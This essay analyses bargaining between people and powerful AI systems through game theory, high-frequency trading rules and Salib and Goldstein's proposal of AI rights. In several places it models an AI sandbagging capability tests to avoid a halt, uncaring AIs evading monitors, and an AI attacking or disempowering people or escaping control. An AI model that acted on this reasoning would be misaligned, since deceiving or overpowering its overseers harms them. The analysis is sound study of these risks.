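Mohseni calculates how much an AI must depend on people if exchange alone is to leave them better off than they were before AI. People and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI reaches its full output only if people get enough to keep working, and otherwise produces a fraction θ of it. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most 1 − θ of the resources, because giving more would leave it worse off than working alone.

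People need a smaller share of resources when they can produce more with it. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of them to be as well off as before. Exchange can then work only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without people. If AI makes resources a hundred times as productive, people need only 1%, and exchange can work until the AI could produce 99% of its output without them. This assumes that these shares are also enough to keep people working. The AI's overall capability makes no difference by itself, because greater capability raises output with and without people in the same proportion.

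Meeting this condition makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. Even an AI that depended on people completely could, with enough bargaining power, pay them just enough to keep them working, which might be less than they had before. People also need to supply something the AI can't get elsewhere. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement.

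People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. If the AI doesn't need people at all and they need a fifth of the resources, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller share as that output grows, so Mohseni expects this leverage to weaken unless people's ability to do damage grows as fast. The contract and property rights that Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose for AIs would be limited in the same way, because they can support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than defecting.

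### When the gap is expected to widen

If both sides expect the AI to become stronger, its promises are less reliable today. Powell (2006) explains why in *War as a Commitment Problem*, using a model in which two states have to divide a flow of benefits. Either state can start a war at any time, which destroys some of the benefits and gives the winner the rest. Both would therefore always prefer some peaceful division to war, but neither can bind itself to respect that division later.

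Suppose people would have an 80% chance of defeating an AI system now but only a 30% chance after its next upgrade, and fighting would destroy 20% of the benefits. The table shows each side's share of the original total.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of a war now | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| A peaceful division that would suit both | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The best people can expect after the upgrade | 0.44 | 0.56 |

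Both sides would gain from a promise to keep the 0.72 to 0.28 division forever. But after the upgrade, the AI could expect 0.56 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.28. People can foresee this, so if they are patient, they do better by fighting now. The AI can't talk them out of it, even if it intends to keep its word.

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If the players are very patient and the shift is sudden, this happens when the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of benefits that survives a war, exceeds the fraction destroyed. For example, if war destroys 20% of the benefits, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

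A gradual shift is less dangerous because the rising side can make concessions in advance. The AI could let people have all the benefits during the first few years, then take a larger share once it was stronger. We calculate that, at a discount rate of 5%, peace is possible in this example if the AI's chance of winning rises steadily over about nine years or more.

The same reasoning covers two other situations. The first is when attacking first brings a large advantage, because a side that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike. If fighting destroys 20% of the benefits at stake, peace between patient players fails when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked. Great speed could create such an advantage. The second is when the concession is itself a source of power, such as a mountain pass or the grocer's sales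 records. Small concessions needn't lead to war, but Powell finds that a single concession can if it shifts power sharply enough.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks these problems are especially likely with AI, because more computing power can bring sudden new abilities and AI systems may improve themselves. He suggests limiting how quickly their capabilities grow. His analysis covers AI with roughly human-level power. If the gap became extreme, he says, the stronger side would lose so little by fighting that strategic models would no longer apply, just as they don't apply when someone steps on an anthill.

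In Mohseni's version, people can halt the development of more capable AI instead of going to war. They halt it if they expect the later bargain to be worse than the present one, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. Slightly more caring AI can make a halt more likely, because it gives people a better deal now and therefore more to lose.

People also need to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, whatever its goals. Mohseni proves that if highly capable AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding their abilities, all of them will do so, and people will learn nothing about capability from the tests.

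Research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offers a reply to the general argument. Monteiro, summarising it in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, attributes most large, rapid shifts in power to deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace always prevails, because a state won't make an investment it knows would provoke an attack. AI companies also choose when to build data centres and train new models, so people may be able to prevent some dangerous shifts by monitoring those decisions. This would be harder if an AI could improve itself in secret.

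States have the same problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't crush them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be very difficult if rivals were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to crush them. It would be easier if they were unsure, since modest reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking first.

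### What could still hold the stronger side back

Even an agent certain to succeed would leave the grocer alone if it would lose enough by taking her resources. With the original figures, that loss, K, would have to be at least 80. People can try to keep K high, for instance by retaining the ability to shut off an AI's power, but the AI has just as much reason to reduce it.

Other partners can also deter the agent from robbing the grocer. Suppose it deals with several other shops, each as valuable to it as hers, and all of them would stop cooperating if it robbed her. If the robbery were certain to succeed, the agent would gain 70 after costs and lose 20 for each partnership that ended. Three other shops would therefore be enough to deter it, because it would lose 80 in total. But the threat works only if the agent still needs those shops and can't rob them as well. If it could rob all four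 at once, at a cost of 30 each, it would gain 280 after costs and still lose only 80.

If there are several strong agents, each might defend the grocer to keep a rival from becoming more powerful, or they might compete for her business. Mohseni finds that competition can give people up to the full value of what they contribute, so it can't help them once they contribute nothing. The strong agents could instead agree to divide her resources. Hume thought such alliances were fragile. He observed that men, if united, were strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women were commonly able to break up the alliance.

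The stronger side might also care about the weaker one. MIRI's essay notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do so with 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI whose goals needed only limited resources would give up almost nothing by leaving people that much, and even slight concern for them might be enough to make it do so.

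The AI must care much more about people's welfare if it always wants more. Mohseni measures this concern as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to people's welfare relative to its own goal. Suppose the AI doesn't need people and has all the bargaining power. If resources become more productive for people as fast as they do for the AI, the necessary weight can stay at about 0.73. If resources become 100 times more productive for the AI but no more productive for people, it rises to about 0.996. The exact numbers depend on how we measure the two payoffs, but the necessary weight approaches 1 whenever the AI's use for resources outgrows people's without limit.

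Concern for people may also be hard to maintain in a population of AIs. If caring AIs give a fifth of their resources to people, uncaring ones keep more and can spread faster. Mohseni shows that the uncaring AIs will take over if punishment takes, on average, a smaller share of their resources than the caring ones give away. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs, they must confiscate at least 40% of the resources of each one they catch. When the monitors come from the same population, they also become less reliable as uncaring AIs spread. Suppose they would catch half of the uncaring AIs in a population that is almost entirely caring, and confiscate 80% of the resources of each one caught. The caring AIs then prevail only if the uncaring ones start out as less than half of the population.

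## Can rules and contracts make up for the gap?

The grocer can't match the agent's speed or intelligence, but she may not need to. Whether the agent cooperates depends on how much it can gain by cheating before she responds and how much it loses afterwards, and rules can change both amounts. They can limit how quickly the agent acts, divide large deals into small ones, or let her take disputes to court.

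### Slowing the fast side

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm is offering a share at £100 when public news makes it worth £101. The firm hurries to withdraw its offer while other firms hurry to accept it, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Even if everyone sees the news at the same moment and has the same equipment, one message must come first. Every firm therefore has a reason to pay for a little more speed. Firms that post offers also charge everyone slightly more to cover what they lose in these races.

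*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. A firm that hears news 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) before its rivals could use that lead only if the interval ended within those 10 microseconds, which would happen about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, everyone who wants the £100 share would bid in the same auction and push the price towards £101.

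Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, measured what the races cost. Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers obtained every message, including the failed ones, that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. For the 100 largest companies, they found about one race per minute in each share, and races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds.

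The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost other traders about 53p for every £10,000 they trade. Eliminating the races would cut the total cost of trading that amount, just over £3, by 17%. Across stock markets worldwide, the estimate comes to about $5 billion a year, though this relies on old data from one exchange. Six firms won 82% of the races. All the other firms together made 58% of the offers that racers picked off but picked off only 20% themselves, so much of the money went from slower firms to faster ones.

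Batch auctions seem to disrupt ordinary trading very little. According to *On frequent batch auctions for stocks*, matching a given set of orders once a second produces nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading. Yet exchanges have not widely adopted batch auctions, according to the same article.

A tenth of a second is long enough to put two fast firms on equal terms, but the grocer would need a rule that let the agent change its behaviour only once a week. That rule wouldn't shorten her reaction lag, so an agent that started cheating on a Friday would still profit for a week and gain about 0.04. It would, however, stop the agent from responding to her choices within a second, which coercive pricing requires. A speed limit therefore does more to change how the two sides divide the gains than to make cooperation stable.

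### Who sets the speed limit?

Online marketplaces could impose such limits on their sellers. Amazon, for example, lets sellers use Amazon's pricing software or software from other companies, and a marketplace can control how often that software changes prices. Brown and MacKay asked what limits a marketplace would choose if it cared about its sellers' profits and, to some degree, about its customers. They used the two-firm example from their study of coercion.

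A marketplace that values customers' gains at least as much as sellers' profits makes the two sellers set prices at the same time. If it values customers' gains half as much as sellers' profits, it gives one seller a speed advantage of 0.23 and some ability to commit to a pricing rule. If it ignores customers entirely, it raises the speed advantage to about 0.8. It stops short of the maximum because extreme coercion would reduce the sellers' combined profits.

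The marketplace may also sell its own products. If it ignores the other seller's profits and gives customers half as much weight as its own profits, it chooses the greatest possible speed advantage for itself. A company that sets the trading rules may therefore be the least likely to want equal speed. The slower seller might also prefer unequal speed, since it can raise both sellers' profits at the customers' expense.

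### Smaller steps

Another remedy is to limit how much the agent can take before the grocer responds, without changing the agent's speed. Suppose she wants to sell it her old sales records for 100 points, and the agent pays only after receiving and checking them. At a discount rate of 5%, their ordinary trade is worth 40 points to the agent, as before. If she sends all the records at once, the agent gains more by keeping the 100 points than it loses by giving up that trade.

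She can instead send a third of the records each week and wait for payment before sending more. The agent can now keep at most 33 by cheating, which is less than the 40 it would lose. The sale takes three weeks, however fast the agent is, because the grocer needs time to notice a missing payment.

The last instalment is the hardest to protect, because an agent that cheats on it loses only the ordinary trade. Earlier instalments can be larger, since an agent that cheats on them also loses the later records. If the agent values the records at twice their price, two instalments are enough, the first priced at 65 and the second at 35. An agent that doesn't pay the 65 loses a profit of 35 on the second instalment, as well as the 40 from ordinary trade. Two equal instalments of 50 would fail, because the agent would keep more by refusing to pay for the second than the 40 it would lose.

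An impatient agent makes this much harder. At a discount rate of 50 a year, the ordinary trade is worth only 0.04 to it. If the grocer limited each weekly instalment to that amount, the sale would take about 48 years.

Some things, such as the agent's access to her bank account, also can't be split. And if the agent could predict the remaining records from the first third, it would have no reason to pay for them.

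### From one fight to many small trades

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies similar reasoning to conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system that spends effort on its own goals, and the state would support the company. A capable AI would expect this and might try to disempower people first, and people would expect that in turn.

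Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the payoffs below, listing the AI's first. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Each tries to disable the other permanently, because a limited attack would invite retaliation, so there is no second round in which to punish anyone. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help either, because it already expects people to shut it down.

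One possible solution is to protect AIs from the worst treatment, for example by banning their deletion. People could still make them work mostly for human purposes:

| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Now people exploit the AI and it obeys, since it gets 1,500 from obeying and only 1,000 from attacking. But this peace is fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 for obeying, and people must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone and it would attack. Together, these conditions require more than 4,000. If a successful attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI, which would be too little. People must also give something up every year to maintain the protection, so the AI has reason to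 doubt that they will.

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to make contracts, own property and sue would work better, because trade benefits both sides. They start with a single sale in which the buyer might not pay and the seller might not deliver. Its payoffs are the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0, so without a contract neither side performs. With a contract, a court makes anyone who breaks it pay damages:

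| | Seller doesn't deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Both sides now do best by keeping the agreement. For instance, an AI could earn computing time by designing a vaccine. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged or destroyed the AI itself, since otherwise people could dictate the terms by threatening it.

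A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and the two sides can keep making them indefinitely. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring in more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. The choice then looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
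| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but it still does best to attack if the other attacks. So each side also has to believe that the other will trade.

### How much trade is enough?

The figure of 1,667 depends on the model's odd assumption that an attacker gets only the payoff in the table and loses everything it has already earned from trade. A real attacker could keep its past earnings, so it would compare what it would gain by attacking with the value of future trades.

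Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades would be needed. But if the players discount too heavily, no number of trades is enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At a discount rate of 5% a year, daily trades are worth about 21,900, which is enough to prevent an attack, but weekly trades are worth only about 3,100. An AI with a discount rate of 50 a year would have to make about 228 such trades a day to reach 5,000.

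Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements, so trade could be worth far more than this. But it would also make both sides richer, which would give an attacker more to seize.

More valuable trade also makes mistrust less dangerous. If future trade is worth 6,000, the AI does better by attacking whenever it thinks people are more than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 20,000, the threshold rises to 94%. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights could help here even if it didn't change anyone's payoffs, because it would show that people intended to trade.

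There is evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these groups were much closer in power than people and a very capable AI might be.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft that extends the model, starts from the observation that people and AI will already depend on each other when the first human-level systems appear. It keeps the single round and changes the payoffs:

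| Dependence on each other | AI attacks peaceful people | People attack a peaceful AI | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI gets 5,000 | People get 5,000 | 3,000 each |
| Moderate | AI gets 4,000 | People get 3,000 | 3,500 each |
| Deep | AI gets 3,000 | People get 2,000 | 4,000 each |

With moderate dependence, people would prefer peace but the AI would still gain by attacking. People can foresee this, so both attack. Deep dependence makes peace an equilibrium without contracts or courts, although mutual attack remains one too. The payoffs are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how much dependence would be enough. They do show that dependence has to be strong on both sides, so making only people dependent on AI would not help.

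### When the AI can ignore the court

Contracts deter cheating only if courts can enforce them. In the single sale, breaking the contract pays 2 if the court enforces it and 5 if it doesn't, while keeping it pays 3. The court must therefore enforce the contract at least two-thirds of the time to deter cheating. An agent that can hide its assets or disguise a breach could bring the rate below that.

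Courts are also slow. To an agent with a discount rate of 50 a year, damages due in a year are worth almost nothing. The grocer could ask for a deposit instead, but it must be larger if the review is slow. If she returned the deposit after a week, it would have to be at least 5.2 points to deter a gain of 2, and the agent would lose more from the wait than the trade was worth. If she returned it after a day, 2.3 points would be enough, and the agent would lose only 0.3 from the wait.

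If the agent can ignore the court completely, the sale becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. Repetition can still sustain small trades but, as before, it can't deter a large enough theft.

Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. Their argument covers moderately powerful AIs, those of roughly human ability, with a wide margin either way. Such an AI might win a fight with people but would risk losing. They think rights would make no difference to an AI that no longer needed people and could reliably overpower them.

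They also think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because it would have to win with almost no losses, before people could destroy what it wanted. People could increase those losses by preparing a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt them. They add that comparative advantage could keep people useful even to a very capable AI, as long as a shortage of chips limited its work, rather than a shortage of the energy that people need.

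Rights might themselves help an AI become that powerful, because it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight. Once an AI has property and contracts to lose, fines and trading bans can deter it. Because a violation might cause no immediate harm, they suggest basing penalties on how much it would help the AI escape control. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

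They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This depends heavily on their model's assumption that conflict is practically certain without rights, so that even postponing it is an improvement. They acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If the chance of conflict without rights were only 10%, granting rights would reduce the danger only if the chance of a later conflict were below 10%, and it would have to be lower still if the AI would do more damage by then.

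### Hiring a fast representative

The grocer could also close the speed gap by using her own AI agent. It could check every file as it arrived and stop cooperating within a second if the other agent cheated. Her agent would need very little intelligence for simple checks, but she would have to trust it to act for her.

The grocer's representative might be honest but easy to fool. Salib and Goldstein note that today's AI systems sometimes agree to foolish bargains, and cite a report of a customer who talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They compare such systems to children, who can usually cancel their contracts under the law. A similar rule could give the grocer a week to cancel any deal her representative made. This would restore her chance to review its work, but her partners would have to wait a week before relying on a deal.

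The other agent might also pay the representative to overlook cheating. Cheating brings that agent an extra 2 a year, so it could offer up to that much. Suppose the grocer pays her representative 0.1 a year and will dismiss it once she discovers the arrangement. By the same reasoning as for the reaction lag, the representative stays honest if

e^(−rL) ≥ 2/(2 + 0.1),

where L is now the time she takes to find out. At a discount rate of 5%, she has almost a year. At a rate of 50 a year, she has about eight and a half hours. Raising its pay would give her longer.

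Hiring a representative therefore helps most if it is patient or has no interests of its own. The grocer has more control over her own software than over the agent's. She can test it on old cases, limit what it may spend, and avoid buying it from the agent's supplier. These precautions protect her less when she can't judge the work even afterwards. She would then need a representative about as capable as the agent, and might find it just as hard to understand.

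### Promises to AI systems

All these arrangements also require people to keep their promises. Suppose a company promises an AI system computing time worth 10 if the system reveals that its goals differ from the company's. If the system expects to gain 4 by keeping quiet, it should speak up only if it thinks the company is at least 40% likely to keep its promise.

Once the company has the information, it can save 10 by breaking its promise. Current law wouldn't stop it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI can't enforce a contract, and that its owner can take anything it earns or delete it for objecting.

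The company may still have a reason to pay if it wants later systems to trust it. If their cooperation is worth 40 to the company today, keeping the promise is worthwhile if there is at least a 25% chance that they would learn of a broken promise and stop cooperating. But the company controls most of what its systems learn about its past behaviour. It could hide a broken promise or invent a record of kept ones, so even an honest company would have trouble proving its honesty. The company could make its promise more believable by giving the payment to an independent trustee in advance, if the system could verify that the trustee existed.

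Promises about the distant future are harder to believe, especially if keeping them will require people to give up more as AI grows more powerful. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AI systems rights early, while people could still control the systems without granting any and take everything they produced. People would then be giving up output they could have kept, which would be better evidence of their intentions than words alone.

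But they also argue that granting rights early is safe because people would probably override those rights after a serious attack. This reassures people but weakens the signal to the AI. If people can easily withdraw the rights in an emergency, an AI has to consider who will decide what counts as one.
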